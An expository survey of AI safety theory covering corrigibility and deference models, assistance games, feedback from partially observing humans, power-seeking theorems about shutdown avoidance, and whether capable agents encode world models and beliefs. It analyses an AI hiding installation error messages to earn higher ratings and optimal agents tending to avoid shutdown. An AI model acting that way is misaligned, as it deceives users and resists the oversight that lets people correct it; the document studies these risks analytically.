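In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi makes deference a goal in its own right. The assistant receives a weighted sum of scores for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease in that order. Deferring scores 1, and acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1.

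Switching from acting to deferring therefore gains 2α₁. It loses at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in side effects and 2Bα₅ in task reward, where B bounds the size of the task reward. The weights satisfy 2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, so the assistant always defers in the one-round game, whatever each side knows and however often the human errs.

In the first file example, the pair loses 3/4 by always deferring if the assistant can't communicate. In Nayebi's version, the assistant can send truthful messages, so it can tell the human which code it has, and the pair loses nothing.

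This is a partial answer to Carey. The assistant defers even if its estimate of the task reward is badly wrong, but the designers need reliable measures of truthfulness and side effects, and these are not small modules. Deference also doesn't ensure a good outcome, so Nayebi further assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever its act is worse than shutdown on average, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Humans with limited information may make this comparison correctly on average and still allow many harmful acts.

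The extension to several rounds is much weaker than it looks. Later rewards could tempt the assistant to break a rule now, so the theorem requires three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to exceed

ε₀ = 2γM / (1 − γ),

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible reward in one round. The margin for side effects is at most α₄, so α₄ > ε₀. The margin for truthfulness is 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, so α₃ > ε₀, and α₂ is larger still. The margin for deference is 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, so α₁ > 2ε₀. Adding these up gives M > 5ε₀ = 10γM / (1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/11.

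With such a discount factor, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of its value. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that hardly plan ahead, whereas the usual worry about shutdown concerns assistants that do plan ahead. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 1/12, the factor that multiplies the errors in learning and planning rises from 1 for one round to 22,621 for five.

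### Steering an assistant in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use "corrigible" in a different sense. They call an assistant corrigible if the human can steer it to any of the possible goals, whatever the assistant believed at first, and their model has no off switch.

In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a shape with both remaining blocks at the side or a shape with one at the side and one on top. A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. A human who wants the side shape must place a block at the side, while one who wants the mixed shape could start with either block. If the robot's prior for the side shape is b, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

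2b / (1 + b).

This is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. For b = 0.2 it is 1/3, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the mixed shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the mixed shape. A human who wants the side shape therefore cannot get it.

A pragmatic robot expects the human to choose actions that inform it. Someone who wants the mixed shape would start on top, because a literal robot is less likely to misread that. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants the side shape, whatever the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. In these games, which they call action-separable, their algorithm takes time proportional to the product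 of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The benefit depends on whether the human chooses informative actions. With b = 0.2, the pair builds the wrong shape with the following probabilities.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human chooses actions to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot does worse when a person who wants the mixed shape starts at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work criticised pragmatic robots for this sensitivity. They reply that a pragmatic robot still responds more to what people do, so a person who learns the convention can always get the shape they want. But the convention covers only goals on the robot's list, so it doesn't protect against the missing possibilities that concerned Carey.

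### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Most developers train assistants with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than by solving a game. In this method, people judge an AI's outputs, a model learns a reward function from their judgements, and the developer trains the AI to maximise that function. According to Garber and colleagues, Lang and co-authors showed in 2024 that if people see only part of what the AI did, this training can reward it for work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

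The reason is that people judge what they believe happened. Suppose a person sees an observation o but not the full run τ. If G(τ) is the run's true value to them and B(τ | o) is their belief, a rational rating is

Σ B(τ | o) G(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible runs. The learned reward therefore contains the person's beliefs as well as their values.

Suppose an AI installs some software. Success is worth 10 to the user and failure −10. The user sees only a log, and believes that a log without error messages means success 90% of the time. They rate a clean log at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and a log with error messages at −10. After a failed installation, the AI can raise its reward from −10 to 8 by hiding the error messages, although the user is no better off.

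Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the assistant's reward depends on the true θ and not on anyone's approval. But Garber and colleagues cite a result by Emmons and co-authors that an assistant in a partially observable assistance game may still do best by tampering with the human's observations.

A developer who keeps using feedback can try to remove the effect of the user's beliefs. In the example, the two ratings give two equations,

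0.9 G(success) + 0.1 G(failure) = 8 and G(failure) = −10,

whose solution is the correct pair of values, 10 and −10. If the developer then rewards the AI for the actual result, hiding errors gains nothing.

This correction works under three conditions. First, the developer needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If the developer used 80% instead of 90%, the same ratings would give a value of 12.5 for success instead of 10. Second, the developer must be able to check the actual result during training, even though the user can't. Third, the ratings must distinguish between the possible reward functions. If the AI had hidden every error from the start, the user would have rated only clean logs, leaving one equation with two unknowns. Values of 10 for success and −10 for failure would fit the ratings, but so would 8 for both, which would mean the user doesn't care whether the installation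 works.

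## Carrying theorems about fully observed agents over to partial observation

Replacing hidden states with beliefs turns a POMDP into an MDP, so some theorems about MDPs also apply to agents that keep a belief. The Bellman equation carries over because it holds for any reward function, but theorems that rely on counting reward functions can fail to carry over. The best-known of these are about power-seeking.

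### What the power-seeking theorems state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in finite MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The result applies to an agent that sees the state, follows an optimal policy and gets rewards that depend only on the state. It is relevant to shutdown because a switched-off agent has no options left.

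A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among the states. Here, "most reward functions favour action B over action A" means that, in every orbit, at least as many members make B strictly better as make A strictly better.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four.

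The general proof also works by swapping rewards. Suppose that after we relabel some pairs of states, everything the agent could do after A is something it could do after B. Then swapping the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours B. No two of them turn into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing A or B.

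The long-run average reward depends only on where the agent ends up. If it can settle in some state other than shutdown, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. The same is true of any other single state where it could settle, such as one spot in a room. An agent that prefers to end up elsewhere can still pass through that spot, but it has to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave.

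Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions, rescaled, and excluding the reward for the state itself. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. In one of their environments, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal for the rest.

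### Why beliefs can't be counted as states

To apply the theorem to a POMDP, we might treat each belief as a state. Over a finite horizon, a finite POMDP has only finitely many reachable beliefs, so it meets the theorem's requirement of finitely many states. The main obstacle is that the proof freely swaps the rewards of states. We can't freely swap the rewards of beliefs, because the reward of a belief b is Σ b(s) R(s), an average of the hidden states' rewards.

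Suppose an agent has three options: state x for certain, state y for certain, or an even chance of each. These are three different beliefs. The even chance has reward (R(x) + R(y)) / 2, which can't exceed the larger of R(x) and R(y), so no reward function makes it strictly best. If we could instead assign the three beliefs' rewards freely, the even chance would be best in two of the six possible orderings.

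Counting beliefs as states that can be ranked in any order can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent can enter either a lit room or a dark room. In the lit room, it sees which of two levers gives x and which gives y. The dark room has three levers, which give x with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and otherwise give y. If we count beliefs as states, the dark room has three options and the lit room two, so the dark room contains the best option in 72 of the 120 orderings of the five options. But the lit room is better for every reward function that values x and y differently, because the agent can always choose the better outcome there.

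A theorem that holds for all reward functions still holds when the rewards must be averages over hidden states, provided its other conditions are met. A theorem about most reward functions may fail, because these averages may not be representative of all reward functions. A theorem that says a suitable reward function exists may also fail. In a finite MDP, we can make any deterministic stationary policy the only optimal one by rewarding the action it takes in each state. But suppose there are two hidden states and two actions, and neither action affects the state or later observations. If p is the probability of the first state, the difference between the actions' expected rewards changes linearly with p, so no reward function can make one action strictly better at p = 0.85 and the other strictly better at both 0.5 and 0.97.

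### Shutdown in the dark

A sound way to carry the theorem over is to leave the rewards on the hidden states and treat each policy as a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. A lottery's value is its average reward. Partial observability then changes which lotteries the agent can choose from.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on and pull one of two levers. A coin toss has decided which lever gives x and which gives y. If the agent can see the levers' labels, it can get x or y for certain. If it can't, each lever gives an even chance of x or y. The table shows how many of the six ways to assign three rewards favour each choice.

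| Rewards to assign | Labels visible | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 4 on, 2 off | 2 on, 2 off, 2 ties |
| 10, 9, 0 | 4 on, 2 off | 2 on, 4 off |
| 10, 1, 0 | 4 on, 2 off | 4 on, 2 off |

With visible labels, staying on wins by four to two for any three different rewards. If the labels are hidden, which option wins more often depends on the rewards. If they are 10, 9 and 0, for instance, a certain 9 from shutdown beats an even chance of 10 or 0. Labels that are right 85% of the time don't restore the majority for staying on with these rewards, because 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 is less than 9.

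Adding one outcome can restore a weaker form of the theorem. Suppose the agent can also reach a state z with certainty and wait there without shutting down. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and z gives one that favours staying on. A majority of reward functions can therefore no longer favour shutdown, even with hidden labels. So a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't require full observability, though this argument requires an alternative as predictable as shutdown.

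Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise but left partial observability to future work. They also warned that irregular randomness can make the symmetry conditions hard to meet, and the hidden labels raise this same difficulty.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem assumes neither full observability nor optimality. It applies to any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses outcomes with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if there is a permutation that turns every θ favouring A into one favouring B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same parameter from different starting points, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. The proof counts the n parameters favouring B that the permutations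 produce from each parameter favouring A.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, given the right symmetry between A and B. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that picks the worst outcome also survives in four cases out of six. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives every time in the two cases where death is worth 0, and half the time in the other four. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the number of outcomes and doesn't require an intelligent or ambitious agent.

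Instead of full observability and optimality, the theorem requires that changing the parameter changes the decision in the right way, and that the permuted parameters are themselves allowed. The second condition rules out counting beliefs as states. For example, if x is worth 10 and y is worth 0, an even chance of each is worth 5. Swapping the rewards of x and the even chance would make x worth 5, y worth 0 and the even chance worth 10, which is impossible for a mixture of the two. We can swap only x and y, so the theorem implies that "y or an even chance" wins at least as often as "x". Counting beliefs as states would imply that it wins twice as often, but the two actually win equally often.

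Some procedures fail the first condition. One that always makes the same choice isn't retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm that can't find the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores better may stay in the room for a key, but leave to fetch a sword if we swap the two items' rewards. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents. They also say they don't see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

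*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees with any utility function over final outcomes, instead of an MDP with discounted rewards. We can write a finite POMDP with a fixed horizon as such a tree, where the agent chooses at each history, chance supplies the observations, and a final chance event determines the hidden outcome. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no such generally useful goal ranks all of an agent's options. With the hidden levers, for example, we can't say whether most goals favour shutdown without knowing how the rewards are distributed. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

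### What counts as a state

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. One critic of the 2021 theorem pointed out that we can add a log of past actions to the state of any MDP. The log affects nothing else, so the agent behaves as before under the original rewards. But different sequences of actions now lead to different states, so the state graph becomes a tree. If every state has the same number of available actions, all branches have the same shape, and every state has the same power when state rewards are independent and identically distributed.

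Suppose an agent chooses on or off, then makes ten button presses, choosing between two buttons each time. If it chooses on, a screen shows the last button it pressed. If it chooses off, the screen stays blank and the presses do nothing. Assume no two outcomes have the same reward.

| What the reward depends on | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Share of orderings that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
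| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The log of button presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner agreed that the tendency disappears in the last row, but replied that this row includes very strange goals. The original reward functions don't depend on the log. Permuting rewards over the logged states adds goals that depend on which buttons a switched-off agent presses, and the goals people give agents are more structured than that. Turner also argued that such a log is unphysical, because it keeps recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists, which a security camera can't do.

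The critic answered that a log may already be implicit in the world. If the environment is deterministic and reversible, and different actions always have different effects, the present state reveals every past action. In Turner's view, the agent's design and the dynamics of its environment determine the representation, so it isn't a matter of taste.

If the agent's goal concerns only what it observes, the blank screen hides the log, and the second row applies. If the goal concerns the hidden physical state, the log may count. Turner's reply is convincing for goals that ignore the log, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are realistic, and the theorem doesn't supply that judgement.

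### From counting to predicting

Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all, because rewards work by adjusting the agent's network during training. In 2023, Turner said an earlier extension of the theorems was correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to alignment, partly because it treated reward functions as goals and real policies as optimal.

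In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the step from these theorems to predictions of catastrophe, objecting that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. They show at most that designers should exercise judgement, because they describe what happens when nobody does.

The later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. An argument for catastrophe needs the premise that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but an agent might keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

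The same paper proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland is much like shutdown, we can't predict what it will do from the number of states.

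Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Each crime added to the list increases the number of permutations of this person's values that favour crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

Dreamland and the action log raise the same problem, since both add states that a realistic goal might not distinguish. To get a prediction from the theorems, we need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. Even without that, we can use the theorems to rebut the claim that an AI would avoid shutdown only if someone gave it a human-like survival instinct. An optimal agent with no such instinct can avoid shutdown because its goal requires it to keep running.

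### Are finite MDPs a good default?

Michael Cohen's online post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* questions the use of finite MDPs as the standard model for AI safety. Cohen argues that their main advantage is that an algorithm can store the value of each state and so avoid evaluating the same plan twice, but that an advanced agent would probably succeed by never considering most plans even once. Cohen suggests using the whole history as the state instead, and objects more to the assumption of finitely many states than to the Markov property.

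Vanessa Kosoy replied that finite MDPs are a good place to start because regret bounds are easier to prove for them. A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy. Some of the methods extend to continuous MDPs, and an algorithm might also learn a useful mapping from histories to a finite set of states.

Cohen doubted that regret bounds are realistic for a very general AI, because no action in the real world can be fully undone. Kosoy answered that weaker bounds exist that require only some actions to be approximately reversible, and that a proposed algorithm should at least satisfy a regret bound in worlds where mistakes can be undone.

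Cohen and Kosoy also disagreed about whether continuous MDPs are much more powerful than finite ones. Cohen guessed that they aren't if the state space is compact (closed and bounded, in the simplest cases) and the transitions vary smoothly enough. Kosoy offered the belief MDP as a counterexample, since it is continuous and, unlike a finite MDP, PSPACE-hard to solve.

Part of this disagreement is about what "powerful" means. A finite MDP can often approximate a continuous one, but it may be enormous. Rounding every probability in a belief to a multiple of 0.1 leaves 92,378 possible beliefs with 10 hidden states and about 20 million with 20.

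A commenter who had studied instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, argued from experience that starting with environments more complex than MDPs would have meant much more work on the theorems for little benefit. The power-seeking theorems partly support this. The idea of swapping rewards carried over to lotteries, but the proof had to be redone and the count changed.

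### Questions for any argument of this kind

1. **What is the state?** Try merging states that no realistic goal would distinguish, or adding a log of past actions. If the conclusion changes, the argument needs a reason for its choice of states.
2. **Who observes it?** If the agent doesn't, list the lotteries that its policies can produce, and not the outcomes it could choose if it knew the hidden state.
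3. **What is optimised?** A reward may depend on hidden states, observations or actions, and these can give different answers. Ask also whether the agent really maximises that reward, or whether the reward only shaped its training.
4. **Does the proof survive the change to beliefs?** Find every step that chooses, swaps or counts the rewards of states. After the change, the reward of each belief must still be the average of the rewards of its hidden states. Check also whether the proof needs finitely many states.

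## Whether a good policy must contain beliefs

Every finite discounted POMDP has an optimal policy that acts on beliefs. This theorem doesn't imply that every agent that acts optimally must compute beliefs, or that a capable AI system must hold probabilities somewhere inside it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results show how to build an optimal controller from beliefs, without showing that a controller needs them.

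The two-step tiger problem shows that an optimal policy need not contain beliefs. Starting from even odds, the best plan is to listen twice. The first sound changes the correct belief to 0.85 or 0.15, but the agent should listen again either way, so it can forget the sound and still act optimally.

### A counter that solves the tiger problem

Over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.75, the agent does have to remember something. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the best policy as listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opening the opposite door. The agent can do this with a counter of left sounds minus right sounds, which needs only five values. After opening a door, the agent ignores the next sound and resets the counter to 0.

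| Counter | Action | Probability that the tiger is on the left, if hearing is 85% accurate | The same, if hearing is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Open left | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| −1 | Listen | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0 | Listen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Listen | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Open right | 0.970 | 0.988 |

The same machine is optimal whether the agent hears with 85% or 90% accuracy, although four of the five beliefs differ between the two cases, so nobody could work out the probabilities from the machine alone. At 80% accuracy it is no longer optimal, because waiting for a lead of three does better.

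The counter sorts histories into the same five groups as the beliefs do, so one could say that it stores beliefs in another notation. But translating the counter's values into beliefs requires a mapping that the machine doesn't contain.

Kaelbling and colleagues call a controller of this kind a plan graph. Its size is hard to predict from the problem. At 65% accuracy the agent needs a lead of five, so the counter needs eleven values. For some infinite-horizon POMDPs no finite controller is optimal, and in some with only two hidden states the agent has to count without limit.

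### Many goals instead of one

The counter performs only one task, but to show that an agent must know something about its environment, we have to assume that the agent can perform many tasks. A LessWrong post on how much information an optimal policy contains gives the extreme case, in which reaching any state meets the goal. Every policy then succeeds, so we learn nothing about the environment from knowing that a policy is optimal.

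Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents competent at a rich enough set of goals encode their environment's transition probabilities. The environment is a finite MDP without a reward function, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, receives a goal and acts deterministically.

The simplest goals require a condition on the state and action to hold now, at the next step or eventually. A designer can chain these into a sequence and join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth.

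The agent must satisfy a regret bound. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which half it pursues. Suppose the coffee machine has a working light and we want to find the probability that brewing scales a clean machine, which is 0.25. We give the agent the goal "Either brew first and then have at most k of the next 20 brews on a clean machine scale it, or descale first and then have more than k of them scale it." The first action commits the agent to one half of the goal, and after that it can only keep cleaning the machine and brewing.

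The chance of at most 4 scalings is 0.41, and the chance of at most 5 is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore descales first when k is 4 or less and brews first when k is 5 or more. This switch shows that the median number of scalings is 5, which puts the probability between about 0.23 and 0.28. More trials narrow the range. If δ is above zero, the agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

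For this transition, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate has the same error bound at a depth of about 900. The error bound is looser relative to the probability when the event is rare. If P is 0.001, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 100 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the regret bound and still know almost nothing about an event this rare.

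Richens and colleagues also prove that their result requires goals that look more than one step ahead. If an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents were trained on random experience and a model was extracted from each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

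The theorem shows that the policy contains information about how the world changes. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't cover beliefs about the current state, because the agent can see that state.

### Three extensions to hidden states

The extraction relies on repeating the same trial many times. At the kiosk with the broken light, the attendant can't always tell when the machine has returned to an earlier state, and the full history never repeats within a run.

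*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) shows that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. The result assumes that the environment resets after each episode, which makes it possible to regenerate a history and probe the agent again from the same point.

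An exact history can take very long to recur. Also accepting histories that lead to approximately the same belief adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples. In the tiger problem, for example, ten sounds can form 1,024 different sequences, but these lead to only 11 beliefs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does not require resets and allows the agent to randomise. It does require δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses between the two halves of each goal by coin toss always gets at least half of the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

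In this version the goals concern the hidden states. The attendant with the broken light would have to bet on how many brews on a clean machine will scale it, without seeing which brews count. After placing the bet, the attendant can act at random and still be optimal, because there is no time limit and the required trials will happen eventually. The agent has to know the transition probability, but it never has to update a belief, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. So the theorem implies that the agent has a world model, but not that it has beliefs. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if goals are stated in terms of observations. For instance, when all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals while knowing nothing about the transitions.

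Nayebi comes closest to showing that memory must resemble a belief. In Nayebi's setup, an agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions, and its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate.

Suppose the bet is on whether the next sound in the tiger problem will come from the left. After "left, left, right" the probability is 0.745, and after "right, right, right" it is 0.154. Both histories end with the same sound, so an agent that remembers only the latest sound has to bet the same way after both. If they are equally common, its average regret is at least 0.33. In general, if the probability is at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other, an agent that can't tell them apart has an average regret of at least

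2γ / (1 + 2γ).

Low regret therefore forces the agent to distinguish such histories, but only where the bets require it. It doesn't force the agent to store probabilities. With a lead of one on the left, betting on the left is correct at both 85% and 90% accuracy. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting of this kind can't, in general, reveal the probabilities behind it.

To recover them, Nayebi makes the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

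2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

An optimal agent with a lead of one chooses between the bet on the left and each of ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It prefers the bet to seven of the lotteries if its hearing is 85% accurate, and to eight if its hearing is 90% accurate. Dividing these counts by ten gives estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 for the bet's probability of winning, and the true values are 0.745 and 0.82. An agent must encode the size of a probability when the answers to its tasks depend on that size, and in the tiger problem they hardly do.

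### When an observer may attribute beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when an observer can consistently describe a physical system as having beliefs and goals. Their system is a machine that receives inputs, updates an internal state and produces an output that depends on that state. The observer supplies a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the POMDP's hidden states. The description has to meet two conditions:

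- when an input that is possible under the POMDP takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that the Bayes filter gives, starting from ψ(m);
- the machine's output in state m is an optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

The tiger counter meets both conditions with the beliefs in either the 85% or the 90% column of the table. At a count of 2, the machine's belief is 0.970 according to the first column and 0.988 according to the second, and no examination of the machine could decide between them. Its goals are also undetermined, since doubling every reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged.

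The beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct. Whether a description fits depends on the machine, not its surroundings, so the counter still "believes" there is a tiger even in an empty building.

Any finite deterministic machine can be described as acting optimally in some POMDP. The hidden state can be an exact copy of the machine's internal state that changes with the inputs in the same way, with a reward of 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine is then always certain of the hidden state and always acts optimally. The existence of a POMDP description therefore shows very little, and an observer needs some further reason to prefer one, such as simplicity or better predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would treat something as an agent if doing so improves predictions, but Biehl and Virgo deliberately replace that test with consistency.

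Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a controller can regulate a system well only by being a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this model could be a policy that always takes the same action. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version for deterministic systems, in which an observer can interpret any agent that keeps things within a set of good states as having beliefs about which states of its environment are possible. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model may also be trivial. A heater with no sensor counts as a good regulator if the room would stay warm enough anyway, and its "belief" never changes. Observers who choose different sets of good states may also attribute different beliefs to the same system.

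*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same research programme, interprets only outward behaviour, so it uses less information than an observer who can also inspect internal states.

### Belief geometry in trained networks

A network that learns to predict text has a harder task than the tiger counter, because training penalises it for giving the wrong probability for the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such networks represent beliefs.

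They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. Because they knew the process, they could calculate the correct belief after every input. They recorded the network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to predict the beliefs from those numbers.

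A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02. The error was similar when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, which shows that it can't produce the fractal from just any data.

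For Mess3, different beliefs give different predictions for the next symbol, so the network might have represented only those predictions. A second process repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third bit that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, so it can be used to test whether the network represents beliefs or only next-symbol predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

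Keeping these distinctions helps the network because they can matter later. Suppose a process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer joins at a random point. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "01" and "10". But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and has a 0.75 probability of being 1 if the observer saw "10".

Theory alone doesn't explain why the beliefs appear in linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. In their trained network for that process, they found the beliefs only by combining all the layers. They didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to do Bayesian updating.

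### Richer processes and language models

Later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, can build this geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to generalised hidden Markov models, a broader class of processes. The extended theory replaces the belief with a predictive vector, which determines the probabilities of all future sequences.

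Natural language is harder to test because nobody knows the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a hidden variable with eight values in realistic text. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the correct beliefs from a model trained on that text. Shai and colleagues also expect natural language to have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network would have to compress its beliefs.

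One control model in that work had seen the eight values as often as the trained model had, and it could also estimate the current value fairly well after enough text. Good estimates alone therefore don't show that the trained model learned how the variable switches. To test for that, the researchers looked separately at the start of each document, before the first switch, where knowing the switching rules can't help. They count the result as support for the view that the model computes beliefs.

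Beliefs in language models needn't lie along straight lines. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model infers the mean and spread of a distribution from its prompt, and its beliefs about them lie on curved surfaces. Several linear probes, each covering part of a surface, can read them. (A probe is a simple model fitted to read some quantity from a network's activations.)

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large language models for belief geometries without first planting any in them. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, and looks for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The main difficulty is that features can form such a shape just by covering different parts of a variable, without representing any uncertainty about it, so the groups it finds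 are candidates that need further tests.

### What an inspector could conclude

If an inspector can decode a belief from an AI system's activations, the activations contain that information on the kind of input tested. But the probabilities may come from the probe. If the tiger counter were built from five units, with one on at a time, a linear probe would perfectly fit whichever beliefs the inspector supplied as the correct answers, whether from the 85% column or the 90% column. The Mess3 result is much stronger evidence, because a single linear map had to reproduce a whole fractal, including points it was not fitted to.

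Failing to decode a belief doesn't show that the system lacks one. The belief may be spread over several layers, lie on a curved surface in activation space, or concern hidden states that the inspector didn't think of.

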